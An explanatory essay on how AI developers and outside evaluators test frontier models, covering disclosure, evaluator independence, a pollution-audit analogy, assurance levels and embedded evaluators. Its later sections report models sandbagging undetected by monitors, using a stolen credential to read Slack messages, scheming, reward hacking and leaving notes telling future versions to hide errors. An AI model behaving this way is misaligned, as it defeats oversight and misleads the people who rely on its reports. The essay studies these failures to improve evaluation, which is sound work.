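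To show why measuring both knowledge and compliance matters, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI gave four models harmless chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

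Bias explains only some of these choices. Google's choices fit a company trying to look safe, because a model with safeguards normally appears less dangerous. Anthropic published the more alarming results and left out evidence that might have reassured people, perhaps because it cared most about whether the underlying model crossed its danger threshold.

Some reports come late or describe a slightly different model. OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent built on o3, in February 2025. It rated the model's risk as "medium" and promised a system card, which it published about three weeks later. For the full version of o1, released two months earlier, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint. It said later changes had mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and judged that the results still applied. That was probably true, but readers had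 no figures to check it with. Short deadlines explain both cases at least as well as a wish to hide something.

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices for years, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He found that the companies usually did not explain why they thought their results indicated safety, particularly for biology and hacking, where the models' results often looked strong. If a model beats most experts on a biology test and the company still calls it safe, readers need to know what score would have changed the company's mind, because otherwise the company can move the pass mark after seeing the result.

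Overall transparency has not been improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run mainly from Stanford, gave developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The organisers also changed the criteria and added companies that disclose little, which explains part of the fall.

Omissions can affect claims about usefulness too. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra did not include GDPval. OpenAI built this benchmark to test economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which seems more relevant to its talk of an "AGI era" than puzzle games do. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI disliked the result, considered the benchmark out of date, or never ran it.

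### When companies publish bad news

Companies also publish results that make them look bad. The OpenAI post that calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" includes a table showing that Astra scored 61.2 on an outside intelligence index, slightly above Sol's 60.9 but well below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

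In a test described in the system card, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, then checked whether an automated monitor reading the model's reasoning would notice. Gooding reports that the monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. OpenAI wrote that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming covertly. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra also extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI chose to publish these results, which suggests that it cares about more than appearances.

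In May 2025 Anthropic published a finding by Apollo Research that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem. The disclosure was still useful, but it harmed Anthropic less than the same finding about the final model would have, because the early version was not going to customers.

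OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that CAISI developed against ChatGPT Agent, a product already on sale. The attack combined two security vulnerabilities with a trick that hijacks the AI. It worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities before it published the account, and presented the episode as an example of successful cooperation. A company is bound to find it easier to disclose a problem it has already solved.

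OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced the decision. Bad in-house results can therefore sometimes stop a launch, but outsiders can't tell how many other worrying results failed to stop one.

Sceptics argue that frightening results are good advertising. A perfect score on a hacking benchmark shows customers that a model is powerful as well as dangerous. In the second paragraph of its launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It also announced $1 billion to subsidise access to Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Those people would need Daybreak more if the new model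 seemed more dangerous.

The objection applies well to dangers that are also abilities, such as hacking skill, but poorly to defects such as stealing credentials, which don't help sell a coding assistant. By this reasoning, a company should advertise hacking skill and play down misbehaviour, and OpenAI's launch post largely did so. The exceptions are the admission about monitoring and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision may have impressed some people, but it meant giving up sales.

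An alarming result can be true even if the company reporting it wants publicity. OpenAI concluded that Astra was a major advance in hacking, and outsiders who had no product to sell based on that claim found much the same. For example, the security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34.

### How outside tests can understate a model

Irregular's results were impressive but less alarming than OpenAI's own. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had given Astra web access, research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Its first working browser attack took 29 hours, but the tested browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and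 Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

The company found more danger than the outside evaluator, Irregular, whereas a simple theory of bias predicts the opposite. The targets were different, so Irregular did not necessarily miss anything. But a company with more time, computing power and knowledge of its model can often draw out more of the model's capabilities, both useful and harmful.

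OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) makes this argument. It cites UK AISI's hacking tests, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget, so that result was a lower bound. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed the model's earlier work instead of losing it.

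Errors can also push scores up. Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR's staff read through the attempts and threw out the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR later found that its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how it treated cheating that no single one was reliable.

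Recent tests by UK AISI show why evaluators need time. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted attack route, and asked OpenAI's models to take over the network's research domain. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with three days, as Apollo had for its very different tests, could finish only one run of that length if it ran them one after another. Running several copies at once would help, but if they all hit the same fault, the evaluator would have little time to fix the test.

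AISI misconfigured a router in this test, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones and made the task easier than intended. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Outside evaluators make errors too, but AISI disclosed all of this in its report, so readers could judge how much it mattered.

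OpenAI has an interest in this argument. In its playbook, it asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, which would often make its models look more useful. Using Codex would also make them look more dangerous on a hacking test, which is less in OpenAI's interest. The advice is sound for measuring both usefulness and danger, and it applies equally to companies' own tests.

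### What a fair comparison would need

According to the playbook, testers who want to find the most a model can do should use the best harness and budget that a capable user might have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or set of harnesses for all of them. If each model gets its own optimised set-up, the report should say that it compares whole systems. By this standard, OpenAI's launch table should have labelled its ARC-AGI-3 comparison as one between whole systems instead of relying on a footnote.

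A better table would have given every model's score in both harnesses. ARC Prize has both scores for Astra and now plans to publish both kinds on its leaderboard. Scores for Sol and Opus 5 in a richer harness on the same private tasks are needed to tell how much of Astra's lead comes from the model and how much from the harness.

OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, because a model that usually fails can cost an attacker about as much per success as one that always succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten and each attempt costs $40. An attacker can expect to pay about $400 for a success. That is close to the $429 that GPT-6 Astra's median run cost on Zero Energy, where it succeeded every time.

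Companies and independent evaluators also need to report how many times they ran a test. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without misbehavior, that limit falls to about 0.3%, a difference that matters for a model that performs millions of tasks a day.

The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, and OpenAI and UK AISI got opposite rankings for Astra and Sol when they tested for it. To find out why, OpenAI could run AISI's supply-chain scenarios and AISI could run OpenAI's test, using the same checkpoints of both models with the same safeguards switched off. If each organisation reproduced the other's ranking, the disagreement would come from the scenarios. If they got different rankings on the same test, they would have to look for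 a difference in the harness or the scoring, or for a mistake.

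## How payment, selection and future access affect outside evaluators

An outside evaluator that is free to publish whatever it finds may still have reasons to go easy on a developer. It may want the developer's money, an invitation to test the next model, or jobs there for its staff. These interests can affect which tests it runs, how hard it pushes a model and how it words a borderline result, even if its staff are honest and don't notice.

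### Four ways to depend on a developer

Fees reward an evaluator for keeping its customer. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please the company. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer can afford to lose that customer, while one that gets 60% would probably have to lay people off.

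Free computing credits create a similar dependence, which is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR uses the tokens that companies provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would hurt its other work too. Evaluators could reveal this dependence by publishing how much of their income and computing comes from each developer. Researchers could check whether it affects results by comparing these evaluators' findings with those of evaluators who test the same models without developer support.

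When a developer chooses its own evaluator, it rewards a reputation for leniency, which can bias results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators differ in strictness, so their ratings of the same model's danger vary with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. A company that knows their habits and always hires the most lenient will get a rating about 5.8 points below what an average evaluator would give. To detect this, outsiders would need to know which evaluators the company considered and turned down. Dropping an evaluator soon after a critical report would also be a warning sign, though the company might have a better reason, such as a new kind of risk to test.

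Even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose if it needs access to a company's next model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lead to them losing future access. Suppose an evaluator expects to test ten more of a company's models, and a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance that the company shuts it out. By publishing the report, the evaluator would lose two future evaluations on average. An evaluator that cared only about safety might reasonably tone down a minor criticism to avoid that loss, because the later evaluations could uncover something worse. METR made a similar judgement when it left some weakly supported criticisms out of its Frontier Risk Report.

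A public log of requests for access, including refusals, would show whether critics get access less often. Readers can also compare how an evaluator writes about a company whose cooperation it needs with how it writes about DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

Shares and job prospects affect individual evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators will have worked at AI companies and may own shares they cannot sell yet. They would lose money if their findings lowered the company's value. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, but finding a clever attack on its model is also a good way to get hired, so the effect of job prospects is harder to predict. A register of shareholdings would reveal the financial conflict. To study the effect of job prospects, researchers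 could check whether evaluators who later joined a developer had treated it more gently than their colleagues had.

### Where evaluators get their money

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its risk assessments. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced a grant from a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. In August 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

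METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened this rule and refuses any donation made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Barnes also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and METR still relies on it. She said that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to hire.

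Epoch AI also depends mainly on donors, although OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had already given it $8.5 million in April 2025. Evaluators can become dependent on a large donor too. If that donor is worried about AI, the groups it supports may find it easier to publish alarming results than reassuring ones. Donors can also lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy too unpredictable to support evaluators at a larger scale.

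OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though they can decline. Commercial firms like Irregular and Vals AI (which benchmarks models on professional work such as law and finance) need customers, so they have less reason to decline than a charity with donors. But a firm that tests released models for many customers could survive without OpenAI's goodwill more easily than a nonprofit that specialises in OpenAI's unreleased models.

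Evaluators are far smaller than the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. UK AISI was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion in mid-2025. If these are annual figures, a company at the top of that range spends the equivalent of METR's $71 million in a little over six hours. Because of this gap, a developer can easily help an evaluator with computing, and the evaluator will find that help hard to refuse.

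### Evaluators who cannot run their own tests

Outside the richest countries, evaluators may depend on others for nearly everything they need to run a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed the tests in 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and who controlled the computing, funding, data and model access. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. Researchers who designed a test without controlling these resources had at most partial independence.

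An evaluator that helps build a test but doesn't run the models can notice that a result looks wrong, but may have to ask someone else to repeat the test. Kenya's AI Safety Institute may have been in this position in 2025, when it took part in an international exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the UK. Its staff built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

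Poverty is only part of the explanation. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises by ten government institutes, mostly from high-income countries, and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. But their conclusion partly follows from their definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. The study also relies on published documents, which may leave out informal arrangements.

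Their distinction between grants and credits is useful for rich countries too. They say an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant while it lasts, but only partly controls a company's credits, because the company can withdraw them. By this standard, METR controls its budget but only part of its computing.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

There is little evidence on what happens when someone changes evaluators' incentives. Some of the best comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court-ordered scheme has since 1996 required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Plants originally chose and paid their own auditors. The safeguards appeared strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

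Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for new rules:

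- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

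The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to re-check a sample of these plants too, without warning their auditors. They could then compare auditors' honesty under both sets of rules.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
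| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' average error, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors tended to report numbers slightly below the limit, which made plants appear compliant but not suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

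Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules. Because these were the same firms, better auditors do not explain the improvement. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants under both systems. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* summarises the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the improvement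 sound more even than it was. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

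The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each rule contributed. When accuracy pay began, readings at plants under the new rules jumped 0.26 standard deviations above trend, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warned that the effects might fade if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

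The regulator adopted much of the new system. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and academic re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL says software now assigns auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice.

### What would carry over to AI

Paying evaluators from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy, and it would make their income depend less on pleasing companies. If companies also could not decline an evaluator or withhold its fee, the evaluator would not need to keep its reports vague to win their business.

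Random assignment is harder because few AI evaluators can substitute for one another. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment took place in a market with 42 audit firms that could do much the same work, but SecureBio cannot replace Irregular on a hacking test. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. An outside body could still choose at random between the two or three groups qualified to test each risk, and keep the chosen group for several models. Even with only two candidates, this would stop the company from choosing the more lenient one. In the earlier example of evaluators who differ in strictness, a company with that choice would gain about 2.8 points on average.

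Re-checks would work for parts of an AI evaluation. A second team could run the same biology benchmark on the same checkpoint, and a large difference in results would point to an error or a change in the set-up. There is no comparable test of whether a model is safe overall. If evaluators were paid a bonus for matching the re-check, a team that found a danger the re-checkers missed could also appear inaccurate and lose the bonus. Paying for each confirmed danger would encourage a wider search, but it would also reward exaggeration.

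Some weaknesses of the Gujarat scheme would also carry over to AI evaluation. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment only while they were there. A developer likewise knows which model it has given to an evaluator, and may supply one that behaves better than the version it uses internally. Around three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a given year, under either set of rules, even though the penalty could be closure. Some had closed or disputed that the scheme covered them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. AI companies can avoid outside evaluation more easily, because it is still largely voluntary.

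Credit rating resembles AI evaluation more closely in that both involve difficult judgements and repeat business with a few large customers. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the idea that the prospect of future fees affects judgement, though it does not prove that any particular rating was dishonest.

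Reputation could protect evaluators from the same temptation. METR's evaluations would be of little use to readers, or to the companies that invite it, if people believed it cleared dangerous models. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but they add that even very concentrated US markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. An AI evaluator's reputation also suffers only if someone discovers its mistake, which may take years if the danger seldom appears.

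### Proposals to weaken the ties

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set standards for evaluators, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding.

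The plan addresses both payment and choice, but if contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a bad report. The fund also depends on developers for access to their models, so a developer could pay its full share and still give the evaluator only four days with an old checkpoint. Companies would need to agree in advance to admit any evaluator the fund sends and to provide a minimum amount of time and access.

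Evaluators can agree on minimum working conditions. If they all ask for the same conditions, a company cannot choose the evaluator that asks for least. Reaching such an agreement is one purpose of the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others founded in December 2025.

Insurers could also fund outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that an insurer has a strong financial reason to want an accurate estimate of risk, because it pays when things go wrong. This argument is stronger for ordinary accidents than for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer cannot lose more than it owns. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurance will work without liability laws that make developers responsible for harm. Brundage and colleagues list regulators, business customers and industry levies as other options, but recommend no single model because there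 is little evidence.

Both groups also worry about people moving between evaluators and developers. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that a researcher could not leave OpenAI and audit it a month later, or audit it and then take a job there. This would reduce the number of available evaluators in a field with a few hundred specialists. Former employees often know best where a company's problems are, and a strict ban on later jobs could discourage people from becoming evaluators. Barring former employees only from evaluating their former employer would keep more of them available.

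Evaluators could start disclosing their financial ties immediately and at little cost. An evaluator could list the income, credits and other support it receives from each developer, along with any shares its staff hold in those developers. Epoch already lists donations of $70,000 or more. Readers need this information to judge how much a tie matters, but the judgment would still be left to them, and they may become so used to disclosures that they ignore them.

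### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an audit could have found. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more time and access and depend less on what the company tells the auditor.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rules on independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of one system and limited internal information | Differences between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
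| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to key systems | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, varied income and published terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Payment from someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
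| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026, but thought that even with heavy investment, AAL-3 might not be feasible until early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a $50 million contribution to a fund could pay for 83 to 167 AAL-1 audits, so money need not be the main obstacle.

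The levels help because "independently tested" could describe either a week with one checkpoint or a year inside the company. An AAL-1 auditor could report that it searched for three weeks and found no evidence of a danger, but it could not vouch for the company's other models. The scheme handles payment less well, because it requires outside funding only at AAL-3 and above, although an AAL-1 auditor has the least evidence of its own and relies most on the company's word. A small fund could pay for these cheaper audits first.

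Employees of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other evaluators were among the paper's many co-authors. Their experience is an advantage, but their organisations would also benefit if more companies bought audits. Not every co-author is responsible for all of the paper's claims.

### Few evaluators, more secrets and box-ticking

There may not be enough qualified people for a large auditing system. Suppose ten developers each release four important models a year, and each AAL-1 audit takes six people six weeks. The audits would take 1,440 weeks of work a year, or about 32 people working 45 weeks each. AAL-3 might require 30 full-time auditors per developer, or 300 people for all ten, which may have been the entire field in early 2026. Brundage and colleagues also think that broad coverage is realistic at the lower levels but not yet at the highest. Training more people takes time, and hiring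 in a rush could produce auditors who can fill in a report but can't draw out a model's abilities.

Using more evaluators also means more people have secrets to protect. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably question whether a nonprofit with a few dozen staff can protect unreleased models from spies. Testing on the developer's premises reduces this risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer's equipment and help.

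Mandatory audits could also become a formality. If companies need a certificate and nobody checks its quality, they will look for the cheapest one. The rules of Gujarat's original audit system provided for certified auditors, standard forms and severe penalties, but the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely looked at them, so more audits of the same kind would not have helped.

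Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US company auditors, with power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. It could also repeat a random sample of tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Without such checks, accreditation would mostly show that an evaluator had completed its paperwork correctly. Strict requirements could burden small developers, who may give up on a product if they cannot afford an audit.

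### When a rival does the testing

A rival developer can avoid some of these problems. It needs no fee, has its own computing power and employs people who know how to test frontier models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. But it found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but made more errors. The results that favoured the rival are the most convincing, because the company reporting them had no commercial reason to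 make them up.

A rival evaluating another company's models has a reason to look hard for faults, since a damaging report could win it customers. It may also choose tests on which its own models do well. Either company could have trained its models, deliberately or not, to handle the situations in its own tests, which would make a comparison on those tests unfair.

Competitors that test each other's models may instead be too lenient. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to test its next model, a harsh report on Anthropic's model may bring a harsh one in return. Both companies also benefit if the public and lawmakers believe the industry can police itself. Since the exchange covered models already on sale, neither company could use its findings to delay the other's launch. An exchange before release would be more useful for safety, but it would give each company an early look at its competitor's product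 and a reason to delay its release.

A larger group of companies could make retaliation harder. For example, OpenAI could test Anthropic's model, Anthropic could test Google's and Google could test OpenAI's, so no company would test its own evaluator. An outside body could assign the pairs at random, choose some of the tests and have an independent evaluator repeat a sample of them. The companies would still share an interest in reassuring the public, so the repeated tests would matter most when all three reported good results.

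## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside team that works inside an AI company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. The team may get to read training records that the company is unlikely to show a rival. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such teams. The terms OpenAI agreed to in November gave evaluators much more access than they usually get before a release, but less than its chief executive had promised.

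### What evaluators can see from inside

In an ordinary pre-release test, outsiders receive a nearly finished model, give it tasks and watch what it does. If it behaves well, they cannot easily tell why. Developers train a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a monitor flags misbehaviour and each flag lowers the score, the model can raise its score either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and outsiders who test it afterwards may not be able to tell which it learned to do.

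In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR said that ordinary pre-release testing could not settle whether they had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

That access could give evaluators evidence that a final test does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, and that such a model passes the final test as easily as an honest one. If the model passes, the chance is still 10%. Suppose also that such a model leaves traces in the training records 60% of the time, that evaluators would find them, and that honest models never leave any. If the evaluators search the records and find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%.

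Apollo Research calls such a search a training-run assessment and wants outsiders to do these assessments routinely. The assessors would look at checkpoints from different stages of training, the model's attempts at its training tasks (known as rollouts), the rewards it received and the data it learned from. They would also look at how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing only the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming.

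According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone reading the training records could find these notes. An evaluator with a week's access to the finished model would have to get it to do something similar again, and the model might recognise the test. Apollo Research (2026) also wants "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in all of them.

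Embedded evaluators can also examine the company's procedures. Developers use their most capable models internally, often before the public gets them, so a model can do damage before any pre-release test starts. For this reason, METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. An outsider with no access to the company cannot find out whether its monitoring software would catch an agent deleting its own logs, or what staff do when an alert arrives.

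Embedding outside evaluators can avoid most of the delay that testing would add to a launch, because the team can start during training. The team also has time to repeat failed tests and to check whether a problem in one checkpoint persists in the next. Company staff still have to take time to explain their systems, and an embedded team needs more explanation than a team that only sends prompts to a model.

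### Working on the host's terms

An evaluator working from its own office at least controls its own computers and notes, but one working inside an AI company may depend on the company for the building, laptops, accounts and staff who know where to find a dataset. The company can slow the work without refusing anything, for example by taking a week to approve a request.

Companies worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and this gives them a reason to keep control. The most valuable secrets in a training run may be simple enough to remember, so bag searches would not protect them. A company can reasonably screen the people it admits, but screening also lets it turn away researchers who have criticized it.

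Control over interviews may matter even more than control over documents. Suppose 40 people worked on a training run and three of them know about a serious problem. If evaluators interview eight people chosen at random, they have about a 50% chance of reaching at least one of the three. They would need to interview 21 people for a 90% chance. If the company chooses the eight, it can leave out all three. Even an honest company might do this by accident if it chooses senior people who explain things well over the engineer who dealt with an alert about the problem.

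Embedded evaluators also spend months alongside the people whose work they judge. Staff who know them may speak more frankly, and the evaluators will understand the systems better. But it is harder to write a damning report about people they have come to know. Every evaluator that needs a developer's permission is also affected by the hope of being invited back, and that hope is probably stronger after a long stay.

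### The summer pilot at OpenAI

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The pilot overlapped with the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in but was separate from it.

CNA reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their account on 22 October.

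METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, an arrangement they had agreed to in advance. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from what they published. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything, and they said they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

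Keeping the long report private was sensible. A detailed public account of gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to exploit them, and a future model could read it too. The ban on disclosing redactions is much harder to defend, because saying that OpenAI removed something would rarely reveal what it was. Under this rule, readers of the summary cannot tell whether anything was removed.

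The pilot was still useful to OpenAI, which learned about weaknesses its own staff had apparently missed. METR ran a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and says it also revealed several new vulnerabilities. In both cases, someone who had not built the monitoring found ways around it within a few weeks. Two exercises are too few to show how common such gaps are, but they suggest that companies should not rely on their own staff to look for them.

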